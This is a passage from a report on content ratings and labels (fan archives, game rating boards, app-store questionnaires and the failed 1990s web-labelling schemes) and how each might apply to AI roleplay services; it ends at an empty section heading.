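AO3's record therefore supports only part of the case for declared ratings. It shows that a very large library can run for well over a decade on labels its writers choose, with a few dozen volunteers correcting them. It can't show whether labels would keep 15-year-olds away from love scenes, because AO3 doesn't try to exclude 15-year-olds.

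### Sites that chose removal

Other sites started with declared labels and later banned the strongest category. FanFiction.net, then the dominant fan fiction site, allowed stories rated NC-17, a film rating for adults only, until September 2002, when it removed the category and the stories in it. AdultFanFiction.net opened to host them, and FanFiction.net stayed very large for years.

After the ban, some writers kept posting explicit fiction on FanFiction.net under M, the highest remaining rating, and in 2012 the site began another round of deletions. Macy, who works for the free-speech organisation FIRE, notes that the site still purges adult stories even though it has a rating for mature ones. Writers could no longer label an explicit story honestly and keep it on the site. The M rating also became less useful to readers who chose it for violence or dark themes, because some M stories were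 explicit ones that belonged under the rating the site had removed.

Tumblr, a blogging site with a large fan community, allowed adult content until December 2018, when it banned most nudity and sexual imagery and used classifiers to find it. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after images of child sexual abuse got past Tumblr's filters. Macy writes, without giving figures, that under the ban Tumblr disproportionately flagged art by black creators and missed actual pornography.

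The web-traffic company SimilarWeb estimated that visits to Tumblr fell 29%, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019. Because February is shorter, average daily visits fell by less, about 21%. The timing makes Tumblr's ban on adult content the most likely cause. The ban is harder to blame for Tumblr's low sale price in 2019, reportedly less than $3 million, because Yahoo, which bought the site for $1.1 billion in 2013, had already written off more than half of that by 2016.

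In 2022 Tumblr introduced labels that let people mark their own posts as mature and say whether the reason is sexual themes, violence or addiction. It then allowed nudity again, though not depictions of sex acts.

The most recent case is Wattpad, a commercial site for original and fan fiction. In August 2026 it clarified that sexual content must support the story and not be its main purpose, Parrish (2026) reported in *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad's Updated Explicit Content Policy*. The medic's love scene would probably survive, since it is one event in a long war story. But a reviewer would have to judge the scene's purpose, which is much harder than judging whether it is explicit. Keisha D (2026) argues in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* that writers facing a vague rule will censor themselves, and that queer stories are usually the first to be flagged.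 The piece comes from an advocacy group and doesn't count the writers who left, but the concern about vagueness seems right.

Funding probably explains much of the difference between these sites. Parrish points out that Wattpad depends on payment processors, several of which have pressed other sites to drop legal adult material. AO3 sells nothing and carries no advertising. Most roleplay operators sell subscriptions, so they also depend on payment processors, and an operator that copied AO3's labels could still lose its adult tier if a card company objected.

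### Tags on character libraries

A library of characters is much like an archive of stories, since people browse both by theme and look for many of the same things. Gupta and colleagues classified about half of the fiction requests in their data as fan fiction. They also compare prompting with AO3's tags. A reader on AO3 combines tags to find an existing story, whereas a reader using a language model describes a story for the model to write.

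AO3 can hold a writer to "No Archive Warnings Apply" because the writer controls every sentence and updates the label when a new chapter changes the story. On a roleplay service, the user and the model write everything after the opening, in thousands of private conversations that the character's creator never sees. A tag such as "war" or "enemies to lovers" can accurately describe the greeting and the character's definition, but not a wound that the model invents on the fortieth turn.

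The creator of the field station therefore can't honestly promise that no graphic violence will follow. Only AO3's opt-out warning would fit, but it would also fit nearly every character in the library, so readers couldn't use it to filter. Some Character.AI creators had independently adopted much the same label, writing in their greetings that they couldn't fully control what a character might say.

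Wrong labels would also be harder to correct. AO3's volunteers act only on what they can find in the text, but a character's offending passage would be in a user's private chat. The user could report it, but other users might never see anything similar, and the volunteer would have to decide whether one bad conversation makes the label wrong. An operator could instead run many test conversations with each popular character and label it by how often those conversations turn violent or sexual. That label would be a probability, and it would become outdated whenever the operator changed the model.

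Some of AO3's methods would work well on roleplay services. The services could link synonymous tags, so that a user who excludes "mafia" also avoids "mob boss", and they could let creators leave a character unrated but not rate it lower than its content warrants. They would have to pay for work that volunteers do for AO3, at least for the few characters that draw most of the chats. They could not copy AO3's full warning list, because it includes material that roleplay services prohibit however it is labelled.

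For a mild label to cover the whole conversation and not just the opening, the operator would have to limit what the model can write as that character.

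## How rating boards and questionnaires classify games and apps

AO3 writers label their own stories, and a volunteer checks a label only if a reader complains. Companies that sell films and boxed games send them to a rating board, which examines them and assigns an age rating under published criteria. Makers of phone apps and downloadable games mostly fill out a questionnaire instead, and software turns their answers into a rating. AI roleplay apps get their store ratings this way.

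### What a rating board examines

The American film board has a fairly easy job, since a film is short and the same for every viewer. According to Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work*, the board's members discuss the film, each member votes and gives written reasons, and the majority decides. A producer who dislikes the result can edit the film or appeal, and overturning a rating takes two thirds of the votes.

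Raters can't watch everything that might happen in a long video game, so the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the US games industry set up in 1994, relies on publishers to point out the strongest content. ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes the steps for a boxed game. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex, language and gambling, including its context and how much control the player has. It also sends a video of typical play, which must include the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating, which ESRB then reviews, sometimes by comparing similar games. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it. After release, testers may play the game to check whether the publisher failed to disclose anything.

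ESRB gives each game an age category (Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen, Mature 17+ or Adults Only 18+) and content descriptors, which are short statements of what the game contains, such as "Blood and Gore". It also notes interactive features, such as whether users can talk to each other, but these don't affect the age category, according to ESRB's *Rating Categories*.

Most of Europe uses Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), which rates games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. According to Ask About Games' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits*, examiners review a questionnaire and footage, then play the game, a process that takes 4 to 10 working days. In the UK, a shop that sells a boxed game to someone below its age rating can face prosecution, though the law doesn't cover downloads.

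PEGI has published 37 rating disputes from 2004 to 2022. It kept the rating in 17, lowered it in 15 and raised it in five. Two of the later cases are relevant to interactive fiction. In 2021 Riot Games argued that the context of an execution-style killing in *Ruined King* made it suitable for younger players. PEGI kept the 16 rating and held that context is not a factor. In 2022 the publisher of *80 Days* and *Overboard!* appealed against an 18 rating for simulated gambling in a text-based adventure. It lost because the game in effect taught players the rules of a casino game.

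Under the 2021 ruling, the medic's attempt to save the wounded soldier would not affect the war story's rating. The gambling decision would be even more awkward for roleplay, because almost any language model can deal a hand of blackjack on request. A strict examiner could rate every unrestricted roleplay service 18 for that reason alone.

ESRB can fine publishers who hide content up to $1 million, and PEGI can fine them up to €500,000 per violation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Actual fines can be far smaller. In 2023 PEGI fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each for not disclosing paid random items in two games. Retailers probably influence publishers more than the fines do, because most large American chains won't stock an unrated game and some refuse anything rated Adults Only.

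### The "Hot Coffee" case

In September 2004 Rockstar Games and its parent company, Take-Two, submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to ESRB. They didn't mention an unfinished sex mini-game, which they had cut from play but left in the game's code, or the unused nude character images on the disc. ESRB's published rules required publishers to disclose content that players could reach with cheat codes but didn't mention content that was unreachable without modifying the code, so the companies were not clearly obliged to disclose either. ESRB rated the game Mature, with descriptors that already included "Strong Sexual Content".

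The PC version went on sale in June 2005, and two days later a programmer posted "Hot Coffee", a small program that made the mini-game playable. Console players found ways to reach it within weeks. On 20 July the ESRB withdrew the game's Mature rating, and the companies agreed not to contest a change to Adults Only.

The two ratings differ by only one year in minimum age, but many national retailers pulled the game. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million. The companies released a patch that disabled the program, agreed to relabel or recall their stock, and later sold a second Mature edition without the material.

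In *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), the FTC charged both companies with deceptive advertising for promoting a game's Mature rating without disclosing all the content on the discs. The companies settled and agreed to review all of a game's content before submitting it for a rating, with penalties of up to $11,000 for each later violation. The ESRB raised its maximum fine to $1 million that year, and it now requires publishers to disclose locked content that could affect the rating.

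A publisher that conceals content can lose a lot of money, although the largest known cost in this case came from unsold games, not a fine. The case also made publishers responsible for material that players could reach only by modifying the game.

### From a questionnaire to a rating

Examining every app this way would be impossible. PEGI (2026) estimates that console stores hold tens of thousands of games, accumulated over more than 20 years. Mobile stores hold several hundred thousand, many of them continually updated, and stores for user-made games hold several million.

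The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which rating boards around the world set up in 2013, rates games and apps with a questionnaire. Developers publishing on a participating store, such as Google Play, describe their app's content once, and IARC's software applies each region's criteria to the answers. The resulting ratings can differ between regions. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) gives the example of *Guns of Glory*, which was rated Everyone 10+ on the American Google Play and PEGI 7 on the Danish one. Developers pay nothing, and IARC has rated more than 19 million games and apps.

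An app can go on sale without an examiner seeing it. The boards monitor ratings afterwards, and stores display any corrections. USK, the German board, also reviews a rating when someone complains. Google's *Content Ratings* warns that Google may remove or suspend an app whose developer misrepresents its content. Google also requires a new questionnaire whenever a change to the app would alter the answers.

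USK has one descriptor for war themes, which would suit the medic's story, and another that translates as "contents for different age groups". It uses the second for streaming services and for apps with shops that sell varied products. The second would also fit a library of roleplay characters, but it wouldn't help a parent much.

### Apple's questions and the war story

Apple runs its own questionnaire instead of using IARC. In July 2025 it replaced the 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and added mandatory questions on subjects such as violent themes, medical content and in-app controls. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025).

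For most kinds of content, developers state whether it is absent, infrequent or frequent, and the app gets the rating that its strongest answer requires. The definitions in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* would produce these results if the war story were an app of its own:

| Part of the story | Apple's category | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The war, throughout | Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ |
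| The sergeant's swearing | Frequent profanity or crude humor | 13+ |
| The wound, described briefly | Infrequent realistic violence | 13+ |
| The wound, at length and in gory detail | Prolonged graphic or sadistic realistic violence | Not allowed |
| The love scene, implied | Infrequent sexual content or nudity | 13+ |
| The love scene, explicit | Graphic sexual content and nudity | Not allowed |

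Apple lists war as an example of a mature theme, so the field station alone would probably get a 16+ rating. One explicit love scene would move the app from 16+ to "Unrated", a category Apple bars from the App Store. AI Dungeon, by contrast, lets creators publish scenarios it labels Unrated.

The wound is harder to classify. Apple's definition of prolonged graphic violence refers to physical conflict, and the shooting happens before the medic's scene begins, but the definition's examples include extreme depictions of human injury. One honest developer could choose 13+ and another could conclude that Apple doesn't allow the app at all. Apple also gives no number at which "infrequent" becomes "frequent".

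The ESRB would probably rate the story Mature for the swearing alone, since Teen allows only infrequent strong language. The explicit scene could fall under Mature or Adults Only. *San Andreas* was originally rated Mature with the descriptor "Strong Sexual Content", while Adults Only covers "graphic sexual content". For a boxed game, several professional raters would decide, but on Apple's form the developer makes that judgment and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower rating.

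### How often declared ratings are wrong

The most careful audit concerns loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what they contain. ESRB and PEGI announced a warning label for them in April 2020, and IARC adopted it. Xiao searched Google Play for popular games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. Of the games that still had them, 71.0% didn't carry the label.

Much of this comes from IARC's policy, which requires the label only on games submitted for rating after February 2022. Many of the most popular games were older, so the figure doesn't mean 71% of developers gave false answers. But parents could conclude almost nothing from a missing label. A roleplay service that added a rating question would have the same problem with its existing characters unless it made every creator answer, as Apple did with its 2025 questionnaire.

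Xiao also found that 60.6% of the games that either ESRB or PEGI had labelled for loot boxes had no such label from the other. By a method that Xiao considers fairer, the share was 16.1%. Most mismatches arose because PEGI had retroactively labelled many older games and ESRB refused to. Xiao identified five cases where a board had wrongly missed loot boxes, though the boards admitted only two. Buyers could generally rely on both boards' labels for newly released games.

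In December 2024 two child safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, published a broader but rougher review. A researcher spent 24 hours reviewing about 800 App Store apps and found over 200 with content or features the groups considered unsuitable for their ratings of 4+, 9+ or 12+. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* reported that the groups chose categories they already considered risky, such as chat, dieting and bypassing school internet filters, so the proportion of about a quarter can't be applied to the whole App Store.

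An app's presence on the list doesn't always mean that its developer gave a false answer. AppleInsider notes that 75 of the apps concerned beauty and body image, and some encouraged 20-hour fasts or starvation-level calorie goals. A developer could have answered every question about sex and violence truthfully and still had an app on the list. The groups concluded that Apple's system missed whole categories of harm. Apple replied that it acts immediately when a rating doesn't match an app's content.

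More recent audits use AI models that read both pictures and text. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) compared Google Play apps with their declared ratings and flagged 10.4% of 2,172 apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. One was rated for general audiences, although its description required a parent to be present. *QwenSafe* (2026) found 21 App Store apps rated 4+ that showed content their developers hadn't declared. These flags are weaker evidence than findings from a person who has used the app, since a model can misread a screenshot or miss content that the screenshots don't show.

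The audit closest to roleplay covers AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. PPC Land's *Deepsee buyers lose age ratings on 60 of 4,346 AI companion apps* reports that Deepsee.io examined 2,882 such listings on the App Store and found 1,469, or 51%, rated 12+ or lower. Of these, 1,058 were rated 4+, the rating for apps with "no objectionable material", including "AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby" and "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend". It is hard to believe that over a third of AI companion apps suit a four-year-old, though some may be tame, and an app's name doesn't prove what its model will write.

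### Fan archives, boards and questionnaires compared

| | Fan archive (AO3) | Rating boards (ESRB, PEGI) | Store questionnaires (IARC, Apple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the label | The writer | Trained raters or examiners | Software, from the developer's answers |
| What anyone examines | Passages that readers report | Questionnaire and footage; PEGI's examiners also play the game | Some apps after release; Apple also reviews apps beforehand |
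| Penalty for a false label | Volunteers correct it and rarely punish the writer | New rating, recall, fines up to $1 million (ESRB) or €500,000 (PEGI) | New rating or removal from the store |
| Cost to the maker | None | A fee | None through IARC |
| Scale | About 18 million works | Tens of thousands of console games (PEGI) | Over 19 million games and apps (IARC) |
| Who enforces age | Nobody | Shops, and UK law for boxed games | Parents, through device controls; Google in some countries |

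The ESRB once charged $800 to rate a game that cost less than $250,000 to develop and $4,000 to rate a more expensive one, according to Retro CDN's *Entertainment Software Rating Board*. A publisher can easily absorb that fee for a boxed game, but someone who spends an evening writing a character for strangers to talk to can't be expected to pay it.

Store questionnaires and AO3 both rely on creators to label their own work, across millions of works, but developers have more to gain from a false label. Parental controls on phones use the rating, so a developer who gives an app too mild a rating reaches more phones, while a writer who labels a grim story as gentle gets angry readers. An operator that ranked characters by popularity or shared revenue with their creators would give those creators a similar reason to choose too mild a rating.

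In Europe, boards and stores mainly inform parents. In PEGI's survey of 5,114 parents whose children play games, 79% recognised its labels. Of those, 50% always followed the labels when buying games and 25% sometimes did. Only 11% of all the parents surveyed would let an outside body restrict their child's games if they could not overrule it. Ratings meant as advice to parents work only if a parent sees them, and a 15-year-old who opens a war story on a roleplay service usually chooses it alone.

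### Why a roleplay service has nothing to submit

Rating boards and questionnaires both rely on the maker knowing what is in a work before its release. A publisher can film the most extreme scene in a game because its own staff built it. The creator of a roleplay character could submit only the opening, since the rest is written during play.

Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 characters from Character.AI. Reading only their openings, at ten minutes each, would take about 960,000 hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work for one person. The roughly 48,000 characters that drew most of the chats in Lee and Joseph's sample would take about 8,000 hours, which a handful of staff could manage in a year.

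A board could instead ask the operator for the most extreme text its model will write, the equivalent of ESRB's video. Unfiltered models would write almost anything, so every service using one would get the highest rating, and the rating wouldn't help users tell these services apart. If a service has a filter, the answer would depend on how hard the testers tried to get around it. "Hot Coffee" suggests that a board could hold an operator responsible for scenes that users reach only by evading the filter. But Rockstar could have described that mini-game in one sentence, whereas no operator can list everything a model might write.

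Questions about frequency fit roleplay somewhat better, because an operator can count how often flagged content appears in its logs or in test conversations. But an average across all conversations may be misleading. Suppose 2% of a service's conversations are war stories, half of those contain a graphic wound, and no other conversation does. Graphic wounds then appear in 1% of all conversations, which an operator could reasonably call infrequent, but someone who plays only war stories would see one in about half of their conversations.

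A change of model can also make a questionnaire answer out of date, even though the app on the user's phone stays the same. Google's rule would then require a new questionnaire, but the operator would first have to notice that the answer was out of date.

Rating an operator's content levels would be more workable for boards than rating its characters. The operator would submit the rules for each level, along with test conversations in which people tried to get past them, and the board would rate the content that got through. That rating could cover millions of characters, but it would depend entirely on how well the operator can keep a model to a level.

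### The ratings AI Dungeon carries

App Pricing Lab listed *AI Dungeon* as Teen on Google Play in March 2026 and 12+ on the App Store, which are roughly equivalent ratings. In late 2025, the game's App Store page listed mature or suggestive themes, horror, profanity, cartoon or fantasy violence, and references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs, all as "infrequent/mild". Under Apple's older scale, only the alcohol, tobacco or drug references required 12+, and the rest would have allowed 9+. The same questionnaire answers give 13+ on the new scale. Adapty, which tracks apps, still showed 12+ in November 2026, perhaps because Apple keeps the old scale for devices with older software.

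The list contains no realistic violence and no sexual content. But adults can switch the service to its Mature level, and Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* compares a Mature scenario with ESRB's Mature rating, which starts at 17. One App Store reviewer warned other users that the stronger material was in the game but off by default. The store ratings make some sense as a description of what a new player is likely to see, but they describe poorly what the service can produce. A parent who reads "12+" can't tell which of these Latitude was describing.

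Other roleplay apps get similar ratings. *AI Tales*, a smaller story app, is rated 13+ on the App Store, also with infrequent violence, profanity and mature themes.

### New rules for chatbots and companions

Since 2025 Apple has moved furthest towards rating generated content. When it revised its questionnaire in July 2025, it told developers to account for AI assistants and chatbots in their answers, according to iClarified's *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). In November 2025 it added a rule that apps must restrict creators' content by age when it exceeds the app's rating, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*. An app can therefore keep a moderate rating and still offer stronger scenarios if it restricts them by age.

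A newer question from Apple may matter more to roleplay. Since 16 November 2026, developers submitting an update have had to declare whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Apple's definition covers a "persistent character" whose romantic exchanges are "scripted or generated". Answering yes brings a minimum rating of 18+. Every app must have an answer by 12 January 2027, according to Apple's developer news round-up, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

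An operator can answer this question without a finished work to review, because it knows whether it offers romantic companions even if it can't predict what they will write. But the question applies to the whole app and treats a shy crush like an explicit affair. The officer in the war story might count if the model plays that character over many sessions with a user who plays the medic. An operator with romance anywhere in its library may have to accept 18+ for everything, including detective stories, or remove the romance for everyone, which would amount to a new blanket filter.

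The game boards have focused on other risks. From June 2026, PEGI rates games with paid random items 16 by default (PocketGamer.biz, *PEGI expands age ratings to cover loot boxes and in-game spending*) and games with unrestricted communication 18 (Gamereactor, *PEGI takes aim at loot boxes with adjusted regulations*). The communication rule targets contact between players, and PEGI's June briefing lists no criterion for model-generated text. PEGI is gradually adding the new criteria to IARC's questionnaire and since October has begun to reclassify some existing games.

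In the European Economic Area, the UK, Australia, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland, Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from getting apps rated 18+. Elsewhere, an adult rating does little unless a parent has set up controls, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Few barriers preventing kids from accessing adult-rated apps* reported that the app stores' own age restrictions were easy to bypass. In July 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple and Google about unreliable ratings, warning Apple that they may give parents a false sense of security (Ossoff, 2026).

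Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined four AI companion services and found that none had robust age checks. The services relied on app store ratings or on the age that users gave at sign-up. The stores based those ratings largely on what developers told them.

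## Why voluntary labels for websites failed

Apple and Google can make developers fill in a questionnaire because developers need the stores to reach customers. In the 1990s the computer industry tried to get websites to label themselves, but nobody could require them to. The US president and the European Commission backed the idea, and Microsoft built support for the labels into its browser. But by the end of 2008 the main organisation behind the effort had stopped work.

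### From PICS to ICRA

In August 1995 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the Web, brought together 39 companies and media groups to design a labelling system. *What's in it?* (Cole, 1996) lists AOL, IBM, Microsoft and Netscape among them. Congress was moving to make it a crime to put pornography where children could find it online, and according to the publisher O'Reilly, the industry presented voluntary labels as an alternative to government regulation.

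The group produced the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a format for labels that contains no ratings of its own. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, compared it to a rule that sets where a label goes on a package and in what font but leaves the wording to others. Anyone could invent a vocabulary for the labels. Both site owners and outside groups, such as a charity that wanted to mark hate speech, could label pages. Parents would decide which labels to trust and what to block, so the same label could block a page for an eight-year-old but not for a fifteen-year-old. In April 1996 Miller predicted that 80% of content providers would adopt PICS within two years.

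The most widely used vocabulary was RSACi, from the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), which had rated video games until ESRB displaced it. Microsoft included RSACi in Internet Explorer from version 3, and Netscape later added it to its browser. In 1999 RSAC became part of a new international body, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which received EU funding and had large internet companies on its board. ICRA replaced RSACi's four numbered scales with 46 yes-or-no descriptors, such as whether a site showed bare breasts or contained gambling.

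PICS was in decline by late 2001. Samyn and d'Udekem-Gevers (2002) found in *PICS rating services* that four of the nine services they had studied in 1999 had disappeared by then, and that only 28 of 146 filtering tools could read PICS labels. ICRA moved to a new label format in 2005, but Internet Explorer couldn't read it, so from about the end of 2006 ICRA asked site owners to add two labels to each site. Its successor, the Family Online Safety Institute, mothballed ICRA in 2008 and shut down the rest of the labelling service in 2010.

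Phil Archer, who ran ICRA's technical work from 2000 to 2008, explained the failure in *ICRAfail* (2009). He wrote the paper because other organisations kept coming up with the idea of voluntary labels, and in it he accepted part of the blame.

### How a label worked

To label a site with RSACi, its owner answered an online form about sex, nudity, violence and language and received a line of code to paste into the page. Readers didn't see the code, but browsers could. It gave each category a number from 0 to 4. *Memoirs from the old web* reproduces the full scale, shortened here:

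| Level | Language | Nudity | Sex | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inoffensive slang | None | None, or romance | None |
| 1 | Mild expletives | Revealing clothes | Passionate kissing | Fighting |
| 2 | Moderate expletives | Partial nudity | Clothed sexual touching | Killing |
| 3 | Strong language | Frontal nudity | Non-explicit sexual touching | Killing with blood and gore |
| 4 | Crude language or extreme hate speech | Provocative frontal nudity | Explicit sexual activity | Wanton, gratuitous violence |

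Parents used sliders in Internet Explorer's Content Advisor menu to set the highest acceptable level in each of four categories, then locked the settings with a password. The browser blocked any page rated above the limit in any category. Anyone who knew the password could override the block.

If a website had published the medic's war story in finished form, the story would have rated 3 for language because of the sergeant's swearing and 3 for violence because of the soldier's wound. An explicit love scene would have rated 4 for sex. The nudity score is unclear because the levels seem to have been written with pictures in mind. A parent who allowed level 3 for language and violence but only level 1 for sex would have blocked this story, though not a version in which the lovers only kissed. This is a finer choice than a film rating offers, but the numbers don't show why the violence is there,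 so a slasher story with similar gore could get the same 3.

PICS also let a label include a digital fingerprint of the page, so software could detect whether the text had changed since someone labelled it. In a roleplay story, the fingerprint would stop matching as soon as the user typed a line.

### The unlabelled web

A filter that relies on labels must either block or allow any page without one. Internet Explorer blocked unlabelled pages by default, but parents could change that setting.

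*Ratings for news sites?* (American Journalism Review, October 1997) reported that 43,000 of more than a million websites, at most about 4%, had rated themselves under RSACi. Parents who kept the default setting, which blocked unrated sites, would have lost nearly the whole Web, while parents who allowed unrated sites would have let through most of the pages the filter was supposed to stop.

The figure of 43,000 probably overstated the number of working labels. ICRA later had about 100,000 sites in its database, but Archer reports that only a fraction of the people who generated a label ever put it on their site, and many soon removed it. Archer would be surprised if the number of sites with an ICRA label had ever reached 10,000.

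The designers had expected labels to spread until there were enough to be useful. Because a small number of sites receive most of the traffic, ICRA tried to persuade the 100 most visited sites to label themselves, but it never came close to getting enough labels. Parents saw no point in using a filter when so few sites had labels, and without parents using filters, site owners saw no point in adding them.

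An EU-funded project produced a filter that read ICRA labels and could also accept plug-in software to classify unlabelled pages automatically. The idea was sensible, but the project had too little money, and some users had to wipe their hard drives to remove the program. In *Experiences from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA)*, a talk given in Düsseldorf, Archer (2010) concluded that once software can classify unlabelled pages well enough, it can classify labelled ones too, so the labels are hardly needed.

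Archer still holds this position. *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail* (2025), a paper for a workshop on age restrictions, predicts that any child protection scheme relying solely on voluntary labels and filters that read them will fail as completely as ICRA did.

### Why so few people took part

Archer sums up the main cause as "why bother?" Site owners got nothing in return for adding a label. Most of the work also fell to harmless sites. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Internet Content Rating and Labelling Systems* (2001) pointed out that no country could force foreign sites to label themselves, so a cautious parent had to block everything unlabelled, and harmless sites needed labels to stay visible.

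One of ICRA's schemes shows how much the reward mattered. For $100 a year, small companies could become associate members and get a link from ICRA's website if they labelled their own sites. About 400 joined at the peak. Nearly all wanted the link because Google ranked sites higher when a well-regarded site linked to them. Some ran adult sites, and when another child safety group objected, Archer put a page in front of the list of associates that asked visitors which kinds of content they wanted to see. The links then stopped improving the associates' Google rankings, and most didn't renew and quickly removed their labels.

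ICRA's full members, who paid far more and sat on its board, never had to label their sites, and most of them didn't. The subject came up at nearly every board meeting Archer attended. Technical staff told Archer they could add a label but needed someone else's approval, and then nothing happened. Archer blames the difficulty of getting a large company to change its website and the board members' lack of seniority. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that saw a benefit in labeling would probably have done it anyway.

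Parents also had reasons not to use the labels. ICRA's first filter made them decide whether to allow or block each of 46 descriptors. ICRA had planned to spare them this with templates, ready-made settings from organisations that parents already trusted. Resnick and Miller had imagined UNICEF offering an "Internet for teens" package. Only a few templates appeared, including one from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and one from an academic who wanted to block pictures of smoking. National film boards were incredulous at the suggestion that they make one, because letting through a single unsuitable site would have damaged their reputation.

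Film raters still protect the names of their ratings. In October 2025 Meta introduced Instagram settings for teenagers that it said were guided by the PG-13 film rating. The Motion Picture Association, which created PG-13, sent a legal demand that called this description "literally false and highly misleading". According to Gizmodo's *The Curtain Has Closed on Meta’s Movie Rating-Inspired Content Filters* (2026), Meta agreed to use the term much less from April 2026 and to add a disclaimer, but did not change the settings.

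Archer doubts that better templates would have helped much. Archer thinks at most a handful of parents would have used the filter even if every site had carried a label, since most expect somebody else to keep the internet safe. This is one insider's opinion, but it fits later experience. *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026) records that some experts at a meeting in October 2025 described low use of parental controls even where they were available.

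### Honest labels that were wrong

Deliberate mislabeling was a much smaller problem. Archer recalls that persistent false labels were always rare, because adult sites did not want children and family sites did not want to look like adult ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since ICRA relied on complaints instead of monitoring labels, and so few people used the filters that hardly anyone could have complained. But the reasoning is sound, and AO3's writers have similar reasons to tag accurately.

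Richard Clayton, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued that even honest website owners could not label their sites accurately. His best-known example was a report on public attitudes to drugs, published on the website of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which quoted members of the public swearing. Like most organisations that used ICRA, the Home Office had given its whole site one label. Declaring strong language would have misrepresented the site as a whole, but omitting it would have made the label false.

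Clayton gives more examples in *Web content labelling*, a 2007 post on Light Blue Touchpaper. The Department of Health had labelled a chapter of an inquiry into child abuse as free of offensive language, although it quoted a boy swearing at a teacher. The culture ministry had correctly declared that its pages discussed gambling, so a parent who wanted to block poker sites would also block an explanation of the Gambling Act. *The Sun*, a British tabloid, rated all its news pages 1 in every category, even on a day when it reported a child's rape in some detail.

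Clayton's main argument is that rating every page honestly takes a lot of time and helps only the small minority of visitors who might object to some detail. One of Clayton's former colleagues who tried this spent a long time on a section about Guy Fawkes, the man caught trying to blow up Parliament in 1605, because it mentioned interrogation methods and the punishment for treason. Most owners would either give up or do what *The Sun* did.

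These mistakes had different causes. The Department of Health's label was wrong because nobody had taken the time to check the page. More time wouldn't have solved the Home Office's problem, because the vocabulary didn't distinguish between using a swear word and quoting one. ICRA's 2008 revision included a new descriptor for factual material aimed at adults, but ICRA never put the revision into use.

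### Why news sites refused

In July 1997 President Clinton asked every website to rate itself, including harmless ones. News organisations soon had difficulty with this. MSNBC had already tried the RSACi rating system on its stories from late 1996. Editors had to rate each article, and readers complained when reports of bombings and murders got a 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped using the system in March 1997.

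A group of publishers suggested a separate "news" label that would exempt real news sites from the four scales. RSAC agreed and asked the group to decide who would qualify. RSAC's director expected to approve *The New York Times* but not the online magazines *Salon* and *Slate*, which he thought ran too much analysis and opinion. That alarmed many journalists. Time Inc. refused to take part, and others compared the plan to licensing the press. On 28 August about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to drop the news label and to oppose ratings for news sites. By the next day *The Wall Street Journal*, one of the few newspapers to have rated itself, had removed its labels.

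Most news sites refused to label themselves, so a parent who blocked unlabelled sites also blocked most of the news. Free-speech groups had a broader objection. The law professor Lawrence Lessig warned that an employer, an internet provider or a government could set the filter just as easily as a parent, and that readers might never find out.

The objection most relevant to roleplay came from Gail Ann Williams, director of conferencing at the WELL, an early online community. She said that rating a conversation in progress "implies screening the behavior of participants". Unlike a finished story, which can be rated once, a live conversation needs continued monitoring by a person or software to keep its rating accurate.

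### The tag that filters adopted

One website label did succeed. The American adult industry had labelled more of its sites than any other industry, but it disliked ICRA's long list of descriptors. It also feared that a proposed .xxx domain for adult sites would lead to compulsory labelling. In 2006 an industry-funded child protection group, now called the Association of Sites Advocating Child Protection (ASACP), introduced a single tag, "Restricted to Adults", or RTA. The tag is the same line of code on every page of every site that uses it, and includes an arbitrary string of numbers that makes it easier for filters to find.

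Archer calls the tag technically naive but admits it worked. Adult sites had a reason to use it, since it helped them argue that they kept children out and didn't need new laws. Tagging a site took almost no effort, and there were no categories to argue about. Filter makers liked the tag because they could add it to the methods they already used.

The tag also avoided the problem of unlabelled pages, because a filter could block pages that had the tag and use its own analysis on the rest. Google's search filter still works this way. Google's *SafeSearch and your website* describes a one-word adult tag as one of the strongest signals for identifying explicit pages, alongside machine learning, and Search Engine Land's *Google merges its SafeSearch help information into a single new document* reports that Google accepts the RTA string for the same purpose. In June 2026, ASACP updated its tools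 for adding the tag (Warren, 2026, *ASACP Revamps Its RTA Labeling Tools*).

The tag's success is limited. Many adult sites and filters use it, but that doesn't prove it keeps many children away from those sites, because it does nothing on a device with no filter switched on. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of adult content. If the medic's war story carried the tag, a filter could not tell whether the wound or the love scene was the reason, so it could not help an adult who wanted one without the other. Some site owners also misuse this kind of label. Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit* lists adding the adult tag to pages that aren't sexually explicit as a common mistake.

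### Which causes apply to AI roleplay

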